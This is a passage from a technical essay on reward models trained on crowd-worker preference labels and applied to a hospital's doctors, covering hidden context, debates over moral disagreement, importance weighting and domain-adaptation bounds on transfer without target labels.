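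But the lawyers do not disagree. If the prompt includes "I live in California", both groups should choose "no", at least once the New Yorkers have looked up the rule, and if it includes "I live in New York", both should choose "yes". With the state in the prompt, the apparent concept shift disappears, leaving a covariate shift from questions about New York to questions about California.

This repair has a drawback, because a source collected in New York may contain no questions about California. The reward model might have learned to prefer "yes" whenever somebody asks about recording a call, or to prefer whichever answer correctly states the law of the named place. Both rules fit every New York comparison equally well, but only the second would work in California, provided the underlying language model knows Californian law. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's truthfulness experiment had a milder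 form of the same problem. A few source comparisons about other states would help to separate the two rules.

Dates can matter as much as places. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention preferences that vary with the day of the week or the month while the reward model ignores the date. Similarly, a medical answer that was right last year may contradict this year's guidelines. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe a robotic assistant that hands people objects, where the side a person prefers may depend on which hand they use. All of these details would be easy to include in the input, but privacy rules make a patient's history harder to include.

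The raters' working conditions may matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters reward. They write the recorded choice probability as an average over raters' states, just as one can average over types of rater. The effects of these states tend to cancel over many labels if they vary independently around a stable norm, but may not if a whole team works under strain for months. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers.

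If they are right, a developer should record how tired the raters were, but not to reproduce the mix of tiredness in the target population. The hospital would presumably want to know what its doctors choose when rested, even if many of them are exhausted. In the phone-call example, the correct value of the missing variable is the state where the user lives, but for tiredness, somebody has to decide which value the model should assume.

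### Leaving out what the rater knows

A physician and a patient may want the same thing and still prefer different answers. Suppose a patient asks about driving after a first seizure, and physicians and patients each compare two answers. One advises against driving until a specialist approves, and the other says driving is fine if the patient feels well. Suppose also that physicians choose the cautious answer 90% of the time and patients 30% of the time. Both groups want the patient to stay safe and return to normal life, but the physicians know how often a second seizure follows a first.

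A developer could add the rater's profession to the input. The choice probabilities would then be 90% for physicians and 30% for patients in any domain, and the concept shift would disappear. This would happen whatever the reason for the difference, even if physicians simply valued safety more. A developer could even record every rater's name. Each rater's choice probabilities would then be the same in both domains, unless that person had changed. But the target's raters would all be new to the model, so their names wouldn't help it predict their choices, nor would they explain why raters differ.

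A more useful candidate for z is information that one group has and the other could be given. A developer can add the risk of a second seizure to the prompt, but can't change whether the person choosing is a physician. If patients who know the risk choose as physicians do, the two groups differed about the facts. If patients understand the risk and still choose differently, the groups differ in their standards, in this case how much danger they would accept to keep driving.

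### An older dispute about facts and standards

Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over how many moral disagreements are really disagreements about facts. In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker challenged ethical relativism, which in its basic form holds that groups can differ in their fundamental values. His best-known example, described in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (Ragsdale, 2003), is lending at interest, which was a sin in biblical times and is routine today. Duncker argued that early borrowers were generally in desperate need, so charging them interest meant exploiting them. Under capitalism, borrowers invest the money and the lender takes a share of the profit. He concluded that there were "not two different ethical valuations of usury, but two different meanings of money-lending".

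The psychologist Solomon Asch argued in 1952 that for relativism to be true, people would have to attach opposite values to the identical situation. He thought that in the usual examples, people are judging different situations. Applied to preference data, this would mean that raters who seem to judge the same input differently are responding to different inputs, and that a full enough description would reveal the difference. Ragsdale's *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021) concludes from this that if value differences come from different understandings of a situation, people may be able to reconcile them.

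Moral philosophy has a close parallel to the phone-call example. Some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), one reply is that each judgment may apply only to the society that makes it. If their conditions differ, the societies might all derive their views from the same basic principles.

Duncker's position can become impossible to refute. If every difference in valuation counts as a sign that the two groups understand the situation differently, no evidence could show a difference in values. Ragsdale asked people to rank a list of values and explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked equality first described something very different from people who ranked it last. This fits Duncker's view, but people may describe equality more warmly because they already value it. Similarly, the lending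 example would be more convincing with evidence that people who condemned interest on loans to the poor would have accepted it on business loans.

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for evidence of this sort when he studied the moral beliefs of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. He held that a claim of fundamental disagreement requires proof that the practice has the same meaning for both groups. In a well-known example from this work, published in 1954, Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, which often died, and the adults were less troubled by it than white Americans were. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain, and did not find one. He concluded that the two groups differed in some basic moral attitudes.

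The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's own idea against this conclusion. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, she objects that practices and words have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can never be certain that both groups are judging the same thing. *Moral Psychology* argues in reply that careful observation and interviews can justify a confident conclusion, and that if the problem were insurmountable, it would count equally against the claim that the two groups share their values. This seems right, since her objection gives a reason to check what people think they are judging, but not to assume that they would agree.

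A study by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen comes closer to preference data, because everyone in it judged one of two fixed texts. They sent hundreds of US employers a letter from a fictitious job applicant. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike, which suggests that southern employers were not just kinder to applicants in general.

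The philosopher Richard Boyd argues that agreement on non-moral facts would resolve almost all ordinary moral disputes. According to the encyclopedia, it is hard to see which fact could do that in this case, since employers in both regions would presumably agree on what had happened and that it was an insult. A defender of Duncker could answer that southern employers might expect worse consequences for a man who backs down. Nisbett and Cohen trace the southern attitude to herding communities, where a reputation for weakness invited theft. But herding has nearly disappeared from the region and the police are widely available, so the attitude seems to have outlasted the circumstances that justified it.

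Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser make a different objection. They argue that the two regions differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult, and that this is not a real moral disagreement. The same question arises for preference data when a majority shrinks but does not reverse. Fraser and Hauser think a better example of moral disagreement is a study of rural Maya in Chiapas, Mexico, who did not judge a harmful act to be worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Urban Maya nearby and Western internet users judged the act to be substantially worse. Clark Barrett and colleagues studied ten societies and found that an agent's intentions mattered a great deal to moral judgments in some and little or not at all in others.

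These findings make it unlikely that every difference in judgment is due to missing facts, but they do not show how many differences have another cause. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would survive under ideal conditions for inquiry, but they dispute what those conditions are. For example, many treat emotion as a distortion, while others think it helps people notice what matters. According to the entry on moral disagreement, any confident estimate is premature until they settle such questions. A developer therefore has to look at the particular case to judge whether missing facts explain the difference.

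### Supplying the missing information

The argument between Duncker and Brandt suggests that developers can test a particular gap by asking whether the groups would agree if each had the other's information. In the seizure example, a developer could show patients the same two answers along with the risk of a second seizure. If the share of patients choosing the cautious answer rose from 30% to 75% while physicians stayed at 90%, the information would have narrowed the gap from 60 points to 15.

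The physician may also lack information that the patient has. A patient might know that losing the car means losing a job, or that nobody else can take a child to school. A physician who learned this might choose an answer that explains how to see a specialist quickly over one that only forbids driving. A test that supplies only the medical facts attributes every remaining difference to the patient, even when the physician is missing information.

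A gap that closes is better evidence than one that stays open, but neither result is conclusive. Patients might choose the cautious answer because the note sounds authoritative, without using its information. A developer can guard against this by giving the risk figure without advice and including cases where the risk is low. If patients choose the cautious answer only when the risk is high, they are probably using the figure.

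The remaining 15 points are harder to interpret. Some patients may value driving enough to accept the risk, and others may not have understood or believed the note. The physicians may also know something else that the developer failed to include. There could always be another missing fact, so the test can never prove that the remaining gap is entirely a difference in standards. That explanation becomes more plausible each time someone supplies a likely fact and the gap doesn't change.

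Even if stating the risk closes the gap completely, that does not help a reward model that isn't given this information. If the real prompts never mention the risk and patients do not know it, their choice probability is still 30%, and a model trained on physicians' labels will still predict 90%. For that model, the difference is a concept shift, whatever its cause.

The test also can't settle whether the patient or the physician is the right judge. Physicians know more about the chance of another seizure, but that doesn't make them authorities on how much risk is worth taking for a job. The patient has a better claim to decide that, although other people on the road share the danger. If patients would choose the cautious answer once they knew the risk, the hospital still has to decide whether to train its chatbot on what they choose now or on what they would choose if informed. Using the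 informed choice is attractive in medicine, where an answer can explain the risk along with the advice, but less so where "what they would choose if they knew more" becomes an excuse for ignoring what people say they want. The hospital has to decide before it collects any labels, because the decision determines whom to ask and what to tell them first.

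## Why unchanged judgments allow transfer without new labels

Suppose the hospital decides to train on what its doctors choose now, and the doctors would choose exactly as the crowd workers would on every pair. The two domains then differ only in their mix of inputs, which the hospital can observe without asking anyone to judge an answer. Importance weighting, the method behind Shimodaira's correction for surveys, corrects for this difference by weighting each source comparison according to how common that kind of input is in the target.

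### The derivation

Let ℓ(x, y) be the penalty a reward model receives when a rater shown input x makes choice y, such as the −log penalty used in training. The developer wants a low average penalty in the target:

L_T = Σ P_T(x) · P_T(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

The sum runs over all inputs and both choices. The developer cannot compute it, because P_T(y | x) describes choices that nobody has recorded. Three steps turn it into an average over source data.

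1. Replace P_T(y | x) with P_S(y | x). This step uses equal choice probabilities, and it is the only one that does.

   L_T = Σ P_T(x) · P_S(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

2. Multiply and divide by P_S(x). This step uses overlap, the condition that P_S(x) is above zero wherever P_T(x) is. Without overlap, some terms would involve dividing by zero.

   L_T = Σ P_S(x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · P_S(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

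3. Write w(x) for the ratio in brackets and combine the other two probabilities into P_S(x, y). This is just algebra.

   L_T = Σ P_S(x, y) · w(x) · ℓ(x, y)

The last line is an average over source comparisons, with each penalty multiplied by w(x). The developer can estimate it from the crowd workers' labels and train on it as usual. Kouw and Loog point out that without the first step, the weight would have to be P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y), and estimating that ratio requires labels from both domains.

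In the running example, everyday pairs make up 90% of the source and 20% of the target, so their weight is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Medical pairs go from 10% to 80%, so their weight is 8. We can use the same weights to estimate how often target raters will choose the longer answer. Source raters choose it on 30% of everyday pairs and 80% of medical pairs, so the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.22 × 30% + 0.1 × 8 × 80% = 6% + 64% = 70%. This is the true target rate, even though the longer answer wins only 35% of the time in the source data.

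### Estimating the weights

The weight w(x) doesn't depend on which response people chose, so unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate it. With two types of pair, the developer can count how often each type appears in each domain. Real text doesn't come sorted into types, but a developer can estimate the weight by training a classifier to guess which domain an input came from.

Suppose the developer mixes 1,000 source inputs with 1,000 target inputs. The mixture contains 100 medical pairs from the source and 800 from the target, so an ideal classifier puts the odds that a medical pair came from the target at 8 to 1. For everyday pairs, the odds are 200 to 900, or 0.22. Because the two samples are the same size, the developer can use these odds as the weights. If the sizes differ, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of source inputs and divides by the number of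 target inputs.

Kouw and Loog review this method and several others. One directly chooses the weights that make the weighted source resemble the target as closely as possible. Another weights each source input by the number of target inputs that are closer to it than to any other source input.

A classifier can also pick up differences that don't affect raters' choices. If the model answering the hospital's questions uses more bullet points than the source's model did, the classifier will give high weights to the few source comparisons with many bullet points. These weights are correct, since such inputs are more common in the target. But if bullet points don't affect anyone's choice, this concentrates the weight on fewer comparisons for no benefit.

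### What the weights cost

Out of 1,000 source comparisons in the example, the 100 medical ones carry 80% of the total weight. A rule of thumb from survey statistics turns this imbalance into an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Since the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the average squared weight. The average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.22² + 0.1 × 8², or about 6.4, so 1,000 source comparisons are equivalent to about 155 from the target. That is plausible, because a random sample of 155 target pairs would include 124 medical ones, not many more than the source's 100.

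The loss grows quickly as overlap shrinks. If only 1% of the source were medical, the weight on medical pairs would be 80 and the 1,000 comparisons would be worth about 16. Kouw and Loog warn that when a few weights are very large, the model fits only those few examples and usually generalizes badly. In theory, weighted training converges only if the average squared weight is finite.

Developers can raise the effective sample size by capping the weights, but this adds some bias. With a cap of 4 in the example, the effective sample size rises from 155 to about 219, while the estimated rate for the longer answer falls from 70% to 63% because medical pairs no longer get their full weight.

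### When a model needs no weights

A flexible enough model does not need weights. Nguyen, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *General regularization in covariate shift adaptation*, note that under covariate shift the same function minimises the expected squared error in both domains. This is also true of the −log penalty, because under either penalty the best prediction at each input is the choice probability, which is the same in the source and the target. Multiplying every medical penalty by 8 makes mistakes on medical pairs count more, but the best prediction for those pairs is still 80%.

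With enough data, a reward model that can tell medical pairs from everyday ones will therefore learn the 80% and 30% figures whether or not the developer uses weights. With limited data, using weights may only make the model's estimates noisier.

If no weight is too large, a model that is nearly as accurate as possible in the source will also be nearly as accurate as possible in the target. A model's excess error is the gap between its error rate and the lowest achievable one. No weight in the example exceeds 8, so the excess error in the target is at most 8 times the excess error in the source. A reward model within one percentage point of the lowest achievable error rate in the source is therefore within eight points of the lowest achievable rate in the target.

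Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states a similar bound for the total error rate and warns that it can become meaningless if even the best model makes errors. Preference data have this problem because raters disagree. In the example, the best model fails to match 29% of source choices, so the bound on its target error is 8 × 29%, or 232%.

Weights help when a model is too simple to fit both kinds of input. Without weights, the earlier model that cannot tell medical pairs from everyday ones matches only 30% of target choices. With weights, it favours longer answers and matches 70%. A model that can recognize medical pairs matches 78% without weights, so improving the model is better than reweighting when both are possible.

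Even a large neural network can be too simple in this sense if it gives each answer a single score. In the earlier case of raters split 60 to 40, comparisons with C put answer B ahead of A. If the target never includes C, those comparisons get zero weight and A ranks first. Without weights, more source data would not correct the ranking.

Weighting can also do harm if the choice probabilities have changed. Suppose doctors choose the longer answer on only 40% of medical pairs. Weighting would then lower the simple model's match rate in the target from 62% to 38%. The developer would have the same source labels and target inputs as before, so they could not detect this harm from the data.

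*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) presents a more extreme pair of cases. The developer's data look the same in both, but only the first case satisfies covariate shift. With enough data, weighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in the first case and raises it from almost zero to 100% in the second.

### Equal judgments without a guarantee

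Ben-David and colleagues' main theorems are about cases where covariate shift does hold. They consider three assumptions that might guarantee success with labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The inputs of the two domains look alike to the kind of model the developer is using.
- Some single model of that kind has a low error rate in both domains.

They prove that covariate shift combined with either one of the other two conditions is not enough. An earlier result shows that those two are enough together, so adding covariate shift is redundant.

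One of their constructions places the inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has one label in the source and another in the target. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each domain, so a model that divides the line at a threshold cannot separate the domains well. Yet a model trained on the source predicts 0 almost everywhere and is wrong on nearly every target point.

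No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 50% on the even points, however many source labels and unlabelled target inputs it has. If those points were all labelled 0 instead, covariate shift would still hold and the developer would have exactly the same data. Any prediction that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other, so the two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

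A hospital would face this situation if crowd workers had judged only questions about patients with odd ages, doctors asked only about patients with even ages, and everyone's preferences reversed with each year of the patient's age. This is implausible, but covariate shift does not rule it out.

The theorem does not contradict the derivation, because the derivation's second step requires overlap and the theorem's construction has none. Ben-David and colleagues add that giving each missing point a tiny probability in the source would not change the result. The derivation would then be valid, but it would put enormous weights on points that a sample of realistic size would almost never contain, so overlap is useful only if it is substantial.

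They conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". This is right about worst-case guarantees, but it would be a poor guide for the hospital. If doctors reversed the crowd workers' choices on pairs common in both domains, no single model could have a low error rate in both. So the third assumption already requires the two groups to judge fairly similarly, and the hospital can't check it without labels from its doctors.

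### How much data would be enough

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that transfer can be hard even with substantial overlap. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the exact conditions. Every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, so no weight exceeds 2. The developer also knows that all target inputs have the same label, but not whether it is 0 or 1. One labelled target input would settle the matter. Without it, the developer needs at least

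√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

inputs from the two domains combined. N is the number of possible inputs, ε is the error rate the developer will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, with ε + δ below one half.

A simple example explains the square root. In a huge pool of pairs, raters always choose the longer answer on half and the shorter answer on the other half, with no visible pattern. The source sample comes from the whole pool, and the target sample comes from only one of the halves. The developer can't tell which half until the same pair appears in both samples. As with shared birthdays in a group, the first match becomes likely once the samples reach roughly the square root of the pool's size.

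If ε and δ are both 0.1 and there are a trillion possible inputs, the formula requires about 775,000 inputs. If the inputs are 20-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs, and the formula requires more than 10⁴⁶.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the label of one input reveals nothing about any other, so it is not a forecast for reward models. It implies that a developer working with text has to rely on similarities between inputs.

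### Overlap in text, and what replaces it

Long prompts almost never occur twice, so two collections of text share almost none of them exactly. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that overlap becomes less likely as inputs gain dimensions, because the domains can differ in each one. A developer can deal with this by assuming that nearby inputs have similar choice probabilities, or that a few features of the text determine the choice.

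The first assumption is called smoothness. It replaces exact overlap with the weaker condition that each target input has source inputs nearby. The simplest method that uses it is nearest neighbour, which gives each target input the label of the closest source input. Ben-David presents a bound on its expected error under covariate shift:

2 · (lowest possible target error) + φ(λ) + 4λ · (√d / C) · m^(−1/(d+1))

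Here m is the number of source labels, d is the number of dimensions, and C is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over suitable regions. λ sets how fast choice probabilities may change with distance, and φ(λ) limits the share of inputs where they change faster than this. The method needs no target data.

However, the guarantee is weak for preference data. In the running example, the lowest possible target error is 22%, so the first term alone is 44%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The first term is this large because the method copies a single rater's choice. The last term shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Halving it takes four times as many labels in one dimension and 2,048 times as many in ten.

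Smoothness also depends on how closeness is measured. An answer that recommends 10 mg of a drug and one that recommends 100 mg are almost identical as text, but a doctor might approve one and reject the other. A developer would usually measure closeness with a language model's internal representation of the text, which may or may not separate the two doses. So the smoothness assumption is partly an assumption about the language model, and unlabelled data can't confirm it.

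The second assumption, shared features, allows transfer across larger gaps. If raters choose the more accurate answer whatever the topic, a reward model could learn to favor accuracy from everyday questions and do the same on medical ones. But as in the phone-call example, it is hard to know which feature the model has learned.

Johansson and colleagues give an example with two features, which we can think of as accuracy and length. In the source, the accurate answer is always the shorter one, and in the target it is always the longer one. Raters in both domains choose the accurate answer. The rules "choose the accurate answer" and "choose the shorter answer" both fit the source perfectly, but the second is wrong on every target pair. Unlabelled target inputs don't help us choose between the rules, because each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains.

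Reducing text to a few features can also make the covariate shift assumption fail, as Johansson and colleagues point out, because whatever is left out becomes hidden context. If the developer keeps only which answer is longer, the running example has complete overlap but no longer has equal choice probabilities. A more detailed description of the input makes equal choice probabilities more plausible but overlap less plausible.

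The difference between two domains is therefore a poor measure of whether transfer can work. Johansson and colleagues compare two pairs of domains using a standard distance between distributions. The distance is smaller for the pair whose source misses part of the target than for the pair whose source covers all of it. For a hospital, which questions have no counterpart in the source matters more than how unusual its questions are overall.

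### What a few target labels add

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how thinly the source covers the target. They draw a ball around a typical target input and compare the shares of source and target data inside it. As the ball shrinks, the source's share may shrink faster than the target's, and the transfer exponent γ describes how much faster. The exponent is 0 if the weights have an upper limit, as in the running example, and infinite if some target inputs have no source data nearby.

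The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. If the source fills a cube and the target lies on a flat slice through it, γ is 1. In the reverse direction, γ is infinite because most of the cube is far from the slice. By analogy, a broad collection of questions that includes some medical ones may transfer to a hospital, even if the hospital's questions would be useless for everyday topics.

Kpotufe and Martinet then calculate how fast the error can fall with n_S source labels and n_T target labels. In the simplest version of their setting, where choice probabilities change at most in proportion to distance and target inputs spread evenly over d dimensions, the error depends on the total

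n_S^( (d+2) / (d+2+γ) ) + n_T

The first term is the number of target labels that the source labels are equivalent to, up to constant factors. With d = 2, 10,000 source labels are equivalent to 10,000 target labels if γ is 0, about 1,600 if γ is 1, 100 if γ is 4, and one if γ is infinite. Depending on γ, a few hundred labels from doctors could therefore add almost nothing or be more useful than all the crowd workers' labels. Because the constants are unknown, these figures indicate proportions and can't be used to set a labeling budget.

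These rates apply even to a developer who knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled data would not improve them. Ben-David and Urner prove that unlabelled target inputs can help under a different assumption, that the developer already knows a small family of models, one of which fits the target. The developer can then use the unlabelled inputs to identify which source examples are relevant for choosing among those models. Redko and colleagues describe the algorithm, which divides the input space into small boxes, discards source examples from any box without target inputs, and fits a model to the rest. Kpotufe and Martinet assume only smoothness, so their developer has no such family to choose from.

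The hospital would not know γ in advance, but Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a method by Berlind and Urner that decides which target labels to request without knowing γ. The method starts with the labelled source inputs and checks the nearest neighbours of each target input. If fewer than half of those neighbours have labels or are due to get them, it requests a label for that input. It reaches nearly the best possible error rate, and it requests no labels when there are enough source data around the target inputs.

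The hospital would then pay doctors to judge only the questions unlike any the crowd workers saw. This works only under covariate shift, where doctors and crowd workers would judge the same question the same way. Doctors would not label questions similar to the ones the crowd workers saw, so the hospital would not find out if doctors judged those differently.

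## Why changed judgments cannot be learned without new evidence

Suppose the crowd workers judged many medical pairs, so overlap is not a problem, and the hospital has logged unlimited unlabelled questions and answers. The hospital still cannot work out what its doctors would choose without assuming that they judge as the crowd workers do, because its records could be exactly the same whether or not the two groups agree.

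In the first world, 80% of doctors choose the longer answer on each medical pair, just as the crowd workers do. In the second, only 40% of doctors choose it. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including the crowd workers' choices and the doctors' questions. The argument has four premises:

1. A label-free method uses only source comparisons and unlabelled target inputs, perhaps with some random numbers.
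2. These data are the same in both worlds, so the method produces the same model in both. If it uses random numbers, it has the same chance of producing any given model.
3. No model is best in both worlds, since the best choice on medical pairs is the longer answer in the first and the shorter answer in the second.
4. The hospital cannot rule out either world in advance.

Any label-free method therefore does worse than the best available model in at least one of the two worlds, and the hospital cannot tell whether it is in that world. More labels from crowd workers would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

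The hospital can limit the damage by choosing at random. The table shows how often each of four rules matches a randomly selected doctor's choice on medical pairs, and how far it falls short of the best rule for that world.

| Rule on medical pairs | Match, first world | Match, second world | Shortfall, first world | Shortfall, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 80% | 40% | 0 points | 20 points |
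| Always pick the shorter answer | 20% | 60% | 60 points | 0 points |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Pick the longer answer 75% of the time | 65% | 45% | 15 points | 15 points |

If a rule picks the longer answer with probability q, its shortfall is 60(1 − q) points in the first world and 20q points in the second. Raising q lowers the first shortfall and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.75. Even then, the shortfall is 15 points whichever world the hospital is in.

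A reward model can also hedge through its scores. If it predicts that 61% of doctors will choose the longer answer, its average −log penalty on medical pairs in each world is about 0.09 above the lowest possible in that world. But the longer answer still gets the higher score, so best-of-n selection between the two answers would show the longer one every time, as in the first row of the table.

Without new labels, the hospital cannot even tell how accurate its model is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if they also determine the target choice probabilities. In the example, the source-trained model matches 78% of target choices in the first world and 46% in the second. Any estimate made without target labels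 would be the same in both worlds, so it would be wrong by at least 16 percentage points in one of them. A coin toss is an exception, because it matches half the choices on average whatever the doctors prefer.

Garg and colleagues also offer a practical way to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its predictions. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. The share of target examples below the same threshold is their estimate of the target error rate. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, so confidence is often informative. But a model's confidence depends only on the input, so a change in the doctors' preferences cannot affect it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail for some kinds of shift.

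### The error that unlabelled data cannot reveal

The best-known bound on the error of a source-trained model comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

Here h is the model. Any two models of the kind the developer is using disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and D is the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs. The joint-error term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that kind can achieve.

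The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves this lowest total. In the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, the models disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

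A developer can measure the source error from source labels, and can estimate D by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But λ includes an error rate in the target. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a term that developers cannot estimate from source labels and unlabeled inputs, and they note that measuring it usually takes at least some target labels. Estimating the measure of concept shift that Chen and Xia propose takes labeled samples from both domains.

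To simplify the example, suppose all crowd workers choose the shorter answer on everyday pairs and the longer one on medical pairs. All doctors make the same choices in the first world but always choose the shorter answer in the second. A source-trained model that can tell the two types of pairs apart makes no errors on the source. Medical pairs make up 10% of the source and 80% of the target, so D is 70%.

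In the first world, λ is zero, so the bound is 70%, although the source-trained model makes no errors in the target. In the second world, the best single model always picks the shorter answer. It is wrong on the 10% of source pairs that are medical and never wrong in the target, so λ is 10% and the bound is 80%. The source-trained model's target error is also 80%, because it is wrong on every medical pair there.

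Now suppose the developer weights the source comparisons to match the target's mix. D falls to zero and the source error stays at zero, so everything the hospital can measure looks perfect in both worlds. The model is perfect in the first world but still wrong on 80% of target pairs in the second. That error now comes entirely from λ, which is 80% with the weights because any single model must be wrong about medical pairs in one domain or the other.

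Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected differences in judgment between domains to be small in practice. That is reasonable for a spam filter, one of their examples, because people mostly agree about what is spam. It is much less obviously reasonable for doctors and crowd workers comparing medical answers. The popularity of the covariate shift assumption is weak evidence that it is true. According to *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* (Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz, 2020), researchers make the assumption partly because, without target labels, no method can overcome the error caused by an arbitrary difference in judgments.

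Even a modest number of doctors' labels can make the crowd workers' labels unnecessary. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculate the weight on each kind of label that minimizes their error bound. Once the number of doctors' labels exceeds roughly V / (D + λ)², where V measures the complexity of the models, the best weight on the crowd workers' labels is zero. A larger difference in judgments therefore lowers this threshold, but the developer can't calculate it without knowing λ.

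### Making the domains look alike

Because developers can measure D but not λ, many methods are designed to reduce D. A common one trains a network to produce internal features that look the same in both domains. It also trains a second network to predict each input's domain from those features, and trains the first network to make those predictions less accurate. The developer then fits a model to the source labels using only these features.

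Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this can fail badly. Their simple counterexample uses points on a line, which we can think of as answer lengths. Source answers are 100 to 200 words long, and target answers are 300 to 400. People in both domains like answers of between 150 and 350 words and dislike all others, so their judgments are the same and one simple rule is right in both domains.

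Suppose the network measures each answer's length from the bottom of its own domain's range. The measured lengths then run evenly from 0 to 100 in both domains, so they can't be used to tell which domain an answer came from. Source raters like answers in the upper half of this range, and target raters like answers in the lower half. Any prediction for a given length is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

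A model that fits the source perfectly is now wrong about every target answer. If the developer had left the lengths unchanged, a model that learned "longer than 150 words is good" from the source would have been wrong about only half of the target answers. Aligning the features reduced D to zero but raised λ from zero to 100%. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting a model to a set of learned features can never lower λ.

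Zhao and colleagues then prove a lower bound for any method that predicts from such features:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the label frequencies in the two domains, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Perfect alignment makes d_Z zero, so the errors cannot both be small if the label frequencies differ.

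This happens because a model that receives the same mix of features in both domains must make the same mix of predictions. In the first world of the unanimous example, the longer answer wins 10% of source comparisons and 80% of target comparisons. If each pair is sorted so that the longer answer comes first, a model with perfectly aligned features picks the longer answer equally often in both domains, so its two error rates must add up to at least 70%. Yet doctors and crowd workers agree completely, and a model without alignment would make no errors.

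The formula gives only 20% for this case, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) points out that if an aligned model makes no source errors, its target error must be at least as large as the entire bound.

The bound is less useful for detecting changed judgments. In the second world, the longer answer wins 10% of source comparisons and none of the target ones. These frequencies are so close that the bound is below 3%, even though the ordinary source-trained model is wrong on 80% of target pairs. If the developer keeps the pairs in random order, the label frequencies are the same in every domain, so the bound is zero.

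In digit-recognition experiments, Zhao and colleagues aligned features between three collections of images in which the digits occurred with different frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly during the first ten or so training iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, although ordinary overfitting to the source might look similar.

Alignment helps with some shifts. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, tested a simple version that adjusts the average and spread of a network's internal features using the target images. It raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. But when they blacked out all but the middle quarter of small images, it lowered accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8% on one dataset and from 65.0% to 52.5% on another. The correct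 labels did not change in any of these tests, so the losses came from the alignment. If judgments had changed too, alignment would have given the network no information about the new ones.

### Assumptions that connect the two groups

One can challenge the two-worlds argument by denying its fourth premise, that the hospital cannot rule out either world. An assumption about how doctors' judgments relate to crowd workers' judgments might rule out one world. The simplest such assumption, covariate shift, rules out the second.

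Weaker assumptions can be enough. If doctors differ from crowd workers only in being more careless, the hospital could keep the crowd workers' ranking without knowing how careless its doctors are, because noise doesn't reverse a majority. The college company's adjustment for income assumed only that preferences within each income group stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work that corrected for changes in the relation between inputs and labels by assuming that they followed a known family of formulas.

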